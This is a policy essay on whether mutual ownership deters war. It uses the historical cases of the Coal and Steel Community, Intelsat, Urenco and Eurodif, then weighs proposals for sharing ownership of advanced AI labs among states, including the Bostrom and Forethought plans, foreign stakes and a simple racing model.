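Mutual stakes are a weaker deterrent to war when each state can seize the other's property. Suppose two countries each own property worth 50 in the other. If both seize it when war breaks out, each loses 50 and gains 50, so the stakes give neither country as a whole a reason to avoid war. They discourage war only to the extent that seized property loses value. If half the value disappears, for example because the factories need foreign parts and engineers, each country is 25 worse off. The private owners still lose everything, so they have reason to lobby for peace, but their governments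 may not listen. States at war can't count on a court to protect their property in each other, whereas courts do protect a company's shares in its rival.

The statistical evidence on finance is more encouraging. Gartzke and colleagues measured how freely countries let money cross their borders and how much foreign companies invested in them directly. The chance that a military dispute would begin in a given year was about 1.05 percent for typical neighbours, and 0.28 percent for otherwise typical neighbours where both measures were one standard deviation higher. But data on direct investment were scarce, so this result rests on about a tenth of the original cases.

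More importantly, neither measure records how much two countries own of each other. A country could attract large investments from all over the world and none from its neighbour. The results therefore suggest that countries open to foreign money fight less, perhaps because investors pull out at the first sign of conflict, but they provide little evidence about the effect of mutual stakes.

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke went further and argued that free financial markets, economic development and similar foreign policy interests explain why democracies rarely fight each other, and that democracy itself has no measurable effect. Other researchers have challenged this. Financial openness can account for the peace between democracies only if it is much more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* reports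 that it met this condition only in the 1980s, and only under one of the definitions of democracy tested.

### Shares for Israeli voters

Countries that invest in each other differ from those that don't in many other ways, so an experiment can show the effect of ownership more clearly. For *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave financial assets to randomly chosen Jewish Israelis before the March 2015 election. The Israeli left and right are divided mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. Left-wing parties wanted to restart peace talks, while right-wing parties were sceptical of concessions.

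Jha and Shayo recruited 1,681 people who had voted before, and kept 1,345 after dropping those who left the first surveys unfinished or answered them carelessly. They assigned 309 people to a control group that got nothing and offered assets to the other 1,036. They offered 414 people investments that tracked Israeli shares, 416 people investments that tracked Palestinian shares, and 206 people vouchers for buying shares, nearly all Israeli. The assets were worth either 200 or 400 shekels, about $50 or $100. Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings. Anyone who didn't enter a decision lost that tenth, which gave people good reason to follow the market.

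The researchers sent no political messages and asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys. When they asked the 840 people who had accepted the assets what the study was for, only one mentioned the election. Participants were therefore unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They reported voting as follows:

| | Control group | Offered assets |
|---|---|---|
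| Left | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Centre, other or did not vote | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Right | 35.8% | 31.2% |

The left gained about 6 percentage points, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The right lost 4 to 5 points, though this result was slightly less certain. Jha and Shayo had recruited extra centre voters, who change sides more easily. When they adjusted for this, the left's gain was 4.3 points and the right's loss was 5.1. Among people who accepted the assets, the left gained about 7 points.

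People offered assets also became more willing to accept borders based on the 1967 lines, a divided Jerusalem, and the return of Palestinian refugees to a Palestinian state, with compensation. Their support for the general idea of two states rose too, but not by enough to rule out chance. Their views on economic policy barely changed. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

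This result supports shared ownership less strongly than it first appears to. Peace talks tend to raise Israeli and Palestinian share prices, which gives shareholders a financial reason to want talks, but that doesn't seem to be why the investors changed their votes. About a third of them had to cash out before the election, and the effect on them was at least as large as on those who still held shares. Assets worth $100 also had little more effect than assets worth $50.

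Jha and Shayo think that following the market taught people how much the conflict cost the whole economy. People offered assets expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy than the control group did. Palestinian shares had about the same effect as Israeli ones, so voters did not have to own part of the other side's economy to change their minds. People given Palestinian shares were more likely to connect their investment with peace, but they took less interest in it, and those shares also did worse during the experiment.

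The experiment is therefore better evidence for financial education than for cross-ownership. It also measured how people voted rather than whether peace followed, and Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud party, which opposed concessions, won the election. Assets had no effect on how Jewish settlers in the West Bank voted, even though the conflict over land concerned them most directly. Nobody has run a similar experiment on heads of government or generals, who have many reasons to fight or negotiate that are unrelated to share prices.

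### Coal and steel under joint control

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best-known attempt to prevent war by sharing an industry. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. Armies depended on both materials, and Schuman said the plan would make war "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible." France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in 1951, and the Community began work in 1952.

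The six countries pooled control but not ownership or profits. Companies still owned their mines and steelworks and kept what they earned, apart from a small levy on production. An independent High Authority enforced a common market without tariffs. It could require companies to report their investment plans and fine those that broke the rules. France therefore had a legal way to see whether German steelmakers were expanding, and it could buy German coal on the same terms as German companies.

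France needed coal from the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, but feared that a rearmed Germany would control it alone. Since 1949 an international authority had supervised how much Ruhr coal and steel Germany could export, and many Germans resented a system that applied only to them. The European Coal and Steel Community addressed both concerns by replacing that system with rules that bound every member equally.

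France and Germany have not fought since, but the Community began after most of the danger had passed. Germany had lost the war, the victors had occupied and divided it, and West Germany had no army until 1955. The United States stationed troops there, the NATO alliance protected France, and the Soviet Union gave the two countries a common enemy. American aid and pressure also helped bring about the agreement.

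These other causes seem to have mattered a lot, because peace held across the whole area that American forces protected, including countries outside the pool. Britain stayed out until 1973 and Norway never joined, yet neither came close to fighting West Germany. If joint control of coal and steel had been essential, their relations with West Germany should have been more dangerous.

The High Authority also had less power in practice than it had formally. When unsold coal piled up in the late 1950s, it asked the member governments for emergency powers to limit production. They refused in 1959 because the largest members preferred to deal with their own mines. Governments that would not let a common authority manage a coal surplus would hardly have let it stop them from preparing for war.

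The Community probably did more to help France accept Germany's recovery. Without it, France might have insisted on tighter controls, and West Germans might have turned against the western alliance. The Community also gave officials from both countries a reason to meet constantly, and its institutions became the model for what is now the European Union. These achievements were important, but they depended on a peace that other forces had already established.

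The six countries that pooled their coal and steel could not repeat that success with their armies. They signed a treaty to create a joint European army in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it two years later, and West Germany joined NATO with its own forces instead. Joint control of coal and steel had been easier for West Germany to accept because the Allies already restricted both industries, so it gave up little real control. A government that fully controls an industry would give up much more by sharing it, which is a problem for proposals for international AI ventures.

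## Could states share ownership of advanced AI?

The United States hosts most of the leading AI labs, so a plan to share ownership with other countries has to offer it more than it would get by keeping the labs to itself. Two proposals are meant to do this. In one, foreigners buy shares in American companies. In the other, allied governments jointly own a single AI project, and the United States makes most of the decisions. Both would slow the race most if China joined, but it might not.

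### Selling shares to rivals

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AI development to companies but letting investors and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The country that hosts a company would set its safety rules. It would also promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

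In the most developed version, a single American company leads the field and trades on a stock exchange. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares up to a high limit, such as 20 percent per country. Anyone could buy shares that carry one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accepted common rules on responsible AI could hold shares that carry 10 or 1,000 votes.

Bostrom thinks this would ease rivalry because a country that expects a share of the profits loses less by coming second. Its politicians and business leaders might also own shares, which would give them personal reasons to avoid a reckless race. Wide ownership should also protect investors from seizure by the host country. Companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with weak courts sometimes take on prominent local families as partners, because those families will then oppose a seizure. American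 shareholders could likewise oppose one.

The company could also keep some data centres and models abroad, where the US government could not easily take them. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to the data centres in the United States. The machines would run only as long as enough countries kept sending signed messages, so shutting them down would take a large group of countries acting together.

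Bostrom doesn't expect shared ownership to end the race. The United States might refuse to sell its best systems abroad, so a rival would have reason to build its own even if it trusted its shares completely. For now, stakes might make rivals race a little less urgently or on a smaller scale. They might also persuade a great power to step back, but only if racing had become obviously and extremely dangerous. Foreign owners would lose part of their profit to American taxes, and some governments would find a treaty more dignified than shares in a foreign company.

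The stakes also go in only one direction, so a Chinese share in the leading American lab would give the United States no new reason to slow down.

Anthropic's stock market listing has brought the world closer to this model, since people in many countries can now buy its shares, though the shares give them very little control.

One critic of the proposal, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid adding to the danger, objected that it would make founders and early investors even richer for having taken that risk. Bostrom replied that it would be wrong to punish people retroactively for following the existing rules, but that governments could add higher tax brackets for enormous gains. Others doubted that the US government could still make credible promises to foreigners. Bostrom answered that investors keep buying American bonds and shares, so they evidently trust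 American property law more than American diplomacy.

That answer is only partly convincing. Foreigners who buy Treasury bonds are betting that the United States will pay its debts in ordinary times, but a foreigner who buys a fifth of the first AGI company is betting that it will hand over a fifth of perhaps the most valuable asset in history, possibly to a military rival.

### What Intelsat achieved

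The second proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The research group Forethought tells its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States led in this technology and could have built a network alone. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and didn't want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries.

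Members invested money, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. They also got free access to the inventions and technical data. Votes depended on how much international telephone traffic a country had, so the United States started with 60.1 percent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Comsat, a private company Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

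The allies still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed another 12.5 percent of the votes on top of the American ones, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the Europeans withheld their agreement for 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions dropped to 8.5 percent, exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia held together. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

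Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. The allies had accepted American dominance on condition that everyone would renegotiate later, and the 1973 terms capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from Comsat. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables then weakened the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

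Intelsat is good evidence that allies will accept a minority share in a strategic technology when they can't build it themselves. Forethought notes that the European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised they couldn't. However, the United States used shared ownership to win a race with the Soviet Union rather than to slow it, and Intelsat did not restrain the Soviet Union, which stayed out and founded its own network, Intersputnik. That network remained small mainly because Soviet technology was behind and most Soviet traffic was domestic.

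### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban all other frontier training on their territory.

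The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. All countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share another 10 percent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries would vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement could matter more than the vote threshold. If companies bought all of the 23 percent and votes were proportional to the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, just over two thirds, but it would still need five other founders to agree.

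To stop the United States from taking over once AGI existed, the project would put half of the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

China could join as an ordinary member. If it instead only stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10 percent reserve. Half of the reserve would be divided equally among countries and half by population, giving China about 0.9 percent of the project if every country qualified. That is very little compensation for giving up a race it might win, so the plan relies much more on the threat of ending all AI-related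 trade with countries that refuse.

The project would move quickly at first. Forethought wants it to fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments. The author admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but considers the extra control worth it. If a rival sped up in response, the project would lose the lead it needs to pause.

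Forethought published the plan as unfinished work and says its main worries are that nobody has governed anything this way before, that a project run by several governments might make bad decisions, and that the project would concentrate a lot of power.

### Two ways to share a uranium plant

Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for shared ownership of a dangerous technology, because the same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Two European companies shared enrichment in very different ways.

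Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to found Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. The British and Dutch governments now own a third each, and two German energy companies own the rest. The partners built plants in all three countries, so no host could seize the whole business. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on matters such as exports and who may have the technology. West Germany could therefore enrich uranium without alarming its neighbours, because Britain and the Netherlands could see what it was doing and had a veto.

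Urenco has lasted for more than fifty years and become one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium. But its founders were already allies, and none of them was racing the others to build a bomb. Britain kept its own nuclear weapons programme separate from Urenco.

France chose a different arrangement for Eurodif, which it founded with several other countries in 1973. The plant was in France and used French technology, which the partners could not examine. In 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent stake after Sweden pulled out. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion for the plant, and in return Iran was entitled to a tenth of the enriched uranium.

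After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its nuclear plans and stopped its payments. When it changed its mind and asked for its uranium, France refused. The dispute lasted until 1991, when France finished repaying the loan with interest, a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares but had no right to the uranium and no say in how the plant was run. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

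Iran was partly responsible for the breakdown, since it cancelled the contract first. Even so, France eventually repaid the money and never supplied the fuel. Foreign shareholders in an American AI company could likewise receive every dividend and still be unable to use its best models.

### The stakes that states already hold

Gulf states are the largest known foreign government owners of the American labs. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX had gained about $20 billion on paper from its Anthropic stake by the end of the first day of trading. MGX and its partners have also bought an American data centre company, and MGX plans a large computing campus in France. Qatar's sovereign fund added to its investment in Anthropic in 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

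The United Arab Emirates gets computing power as well as profit. Under a May 2025 agreement, it is building a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American chips and has promised to finance data centres in the United States that are at least as large as its own. The Emirates and Qatar show that some states will accept a share of AI developed by others. But neither had much chance of winning the race alone, so their investments probably didn't remove a competitor.

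These investors also create political problems. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) asks how Anthropic can warn against AI in the hands of repressive governments when Abu Dhabi is one of its owners. A Chinese stake would provoke much stronger objections.

The US government may become an owner. In June 2026 President Trump said it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026). Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs want government stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

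A government that owned 5 percent of every American lab would care less about which of them won, but slightly more about one of them beating China. The stake could therefore ease competition among American labs while intensifying competition with China.

The US government also earns money from Chinese AI development. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. When the government allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip, it raised its cut to 25 percent. Under the January 2026 rules, it collects this as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

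This gives the United States an interest in how much Chinese labs spend, but not in whether they succeed or avoid accidents. The amounts are also too small to influence policy. Sales of $10 billion would bring in $2.5 billion, less than 0.05 percent of federal spending.

TikTok's American business is the closest example of a joint venture between American and Chinese owners of an AI-driven business. A 2024 law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app or face a ban. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred responsibility for the app's data security, content moderation and recommendation algorithm to a new company with a mostly American board. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each own 15 percent of the new company. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, along with the advertising and shopping businesses, and licenses its algorithm to the venture.

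ByteDance's share is almost exactly the 20 percent in Bostrom's example, but the company reached it by losing control of a business it had owned outright. The price was also low, with Vice President Vance valuing the American business at about $14 billion, far below many analysts' estimates. A Chinese official considering a stake in an American AI lab would probably study this case closely.

Current law would prevent such a stake anyway. Since February 2025, official American policy has been to use the federal committee that reviews foreign investments to keep Chinese investors out of sensitive American technology. American rules that took effect in January 2025 prohibit some investments in Chinese companies that make advanced chips or train very large AI systems, and Congress put similar limits into law that December. Americans can generally still buy publicly traded Chinese shares, so small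 financial ties remain possible, but a one-fifth stake in a frontier lab would require both governments to change their policies.

### How safe would a foreign stake have to be?

A host government can take a foreign owner's stake, or its value, without military force. It can impose a special tax, force a sale, make the company issue new shares to somebody else, or forbid the company to pay dividends abroad.

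An example with invented numbers shows how much of this risk a stake can withstand. A leading country and a follower compete for AI worth 100, and the follower owns 20 percent of the leader's AI company. If the follower holds back, the leader wins safely and the follower's stake is worth 20. If the follower races, there is a 40 percent chance of an accident that destroys the prize for both. If there is no accident, the follower has a 10 percent chance of winning the full 100, and if it loses, it still has its stake in the leader's company.

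Racing is then worth 16.8 to the follower, with 6 from the chance of winning and 10.8 from the stake. Holding back is worth 20, so a secure stake stops the race. Without the stake, racing would be worth 6 and holding back nothing. If the leader might seize the shares after winning, holding back loses more value than racing does, and the follower races once the chance of seizure exceeds about 35 percent.

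The answer depends heavily on how good the follower's chances are:

| Follower's chance of winning without an accident | Value of racing with a secure stake | Chance of seizure above which it races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.4 | 65% |
| 10% | 16.8 | 35% |
| 15% | 19.2 | 8% |
| 20% | 21.6 | Races even if the stake is secure |

China's labs are only months behind, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. In those rows, a 20 percent stake would be too small, or would work only if China were almost certain that the United States would honour it.

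The leader could make racing less attractive by cancelling the stake if the follower raced. In the 10 percent case, racing would then be worth only 6, and the follower would hold back unless the chance of losing its shares even if it didn't race was above 70 percent. For this to work, the leader must be able to find out reliably whether the follower is racing, and the follower must believe that the leader won't invent an excuse to cancel the stake.

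The example counts only the prize, but an AI disaster could also destroy much of what a country already has. If that is worth another 100, a follower with a 10 percent chance of winning and no stake would hold back if it put the risk of disaster above about 9 percent. A secure 20 percent stake lowers that cutoff to about 6 percent, so the stake changes the decision only for a government whose estimate is between about 6 and 9 percent. Convincing a government that the danger is real could do more to hold it back than offering it shares.

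Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to think the United States might seize a stake. If AI improved itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become more powerful than any existing state. A government that saw a private company getting close to this would probably take control of it. Bostrom's shareholders would then be relying on property law when the host government had the most reason to ignore it.

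A recent seizure suggests that assets abroad give foreign owners some protection. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, which finished most of its chips. Carmakers around the world began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order within two months. Data centres in other countries could give foreign shareholders similar leverage over an American AI company.

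But that leverage may not last. Nexperia's Dutch plants needed the Chinese factory, while an AI company that lost its foreign data centres could still run its best model at home, though more slowly. Kill switches are meant to prevent this, but the host's soldiers would control the buildings that contain them. Forethought's list of unsolved problems includes whether anyone could enforce an agreement on a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

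### When a share of the profit is not enough

Companies mostly want money, but states also care about their power relative to rivals. In the example, a follower that holds back gets 20 while the leader gets 80. Suppose the follower's government counts each dollar the leader gains as a loss to itself. If it puts that loss at more than about 9 cents, it will race even though its stake is perfectly secure. A 50 percent stake would raise that threshold to about 74 cents, but no leader is likely to give a rival half.

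This objection is the hardest to answer with a better contract, because economic power can turn into military power. Bostrom acknowledges that a large enough gap in growth would probably also produce a gap in military strength. A rival that received a fifth of the profits could buy many weapons, but perhaps not the AI that improved the other side's weapons.

Intelsat avoided the problem because armed forces built their own satellites and left the civilian network to everyone else. Urenco's members also had separate arrangements for their defence. Military and civilian uses of AI are harder to separate, since a model that can plan a company's logistics can probably plan an army's.

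A stake could still help as part of a larger settlement. Bostrom suggests adding arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts. Forethought argues that countries outside the project need credible assurances about their sovereignty, or they may steal models, cut corners on safety or attack. If those assurances worked, a government would have less reason to fear the other side's gains, and its share of the profits would matter more. But an agreement strong enough to settle those fears might be able to limit the race directly.

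### Sharing ownership without spreading the technology

Urenco was meant to keep uranium enrichment under joint control, and its worst failure was a leak of its centrifuge designs through a subcontractor. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had access to the designs while working for the subcontractor, a Dutch engineering firm, from 1972 to 1975. He took them home, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

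Urenco has since shown that a company can share the output of a dangerous technology without sharing the design. Its plant in New Mexico enriches uranium for American power stations with centrifuges made in Europe, and the Americans who work there are not allowed to see how the machines are built. AI companies do something similar when they let customers use a model over the internet without giving them the weights.

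A stolen model would spread faster than a stolen centrifuge design. Khan's colleagues needed years to turn the designs into working machines, while a thief who copied a model's weights could run them as soon as he had enough chips. Bostrom considers the risk of theft a serious weakness of any international project with staff from many countries, and prefers a company partly because foreigners can own it without working there. Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would make theft harder, but the project's engineers would still need to use the whole model to improve it.

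Owners can speed up AI development by funding it, even if they never see the technology. MGX took part in one of Anthropic's funding rounds and said the money would expand the computing capacity for Claude, Varghese reports. A government that wanted a stake without funding a faster race could buy existing shares from other investors, because the company would receive none of the money. Very large purchases would still raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise more money, so the government would have to buy slowly.
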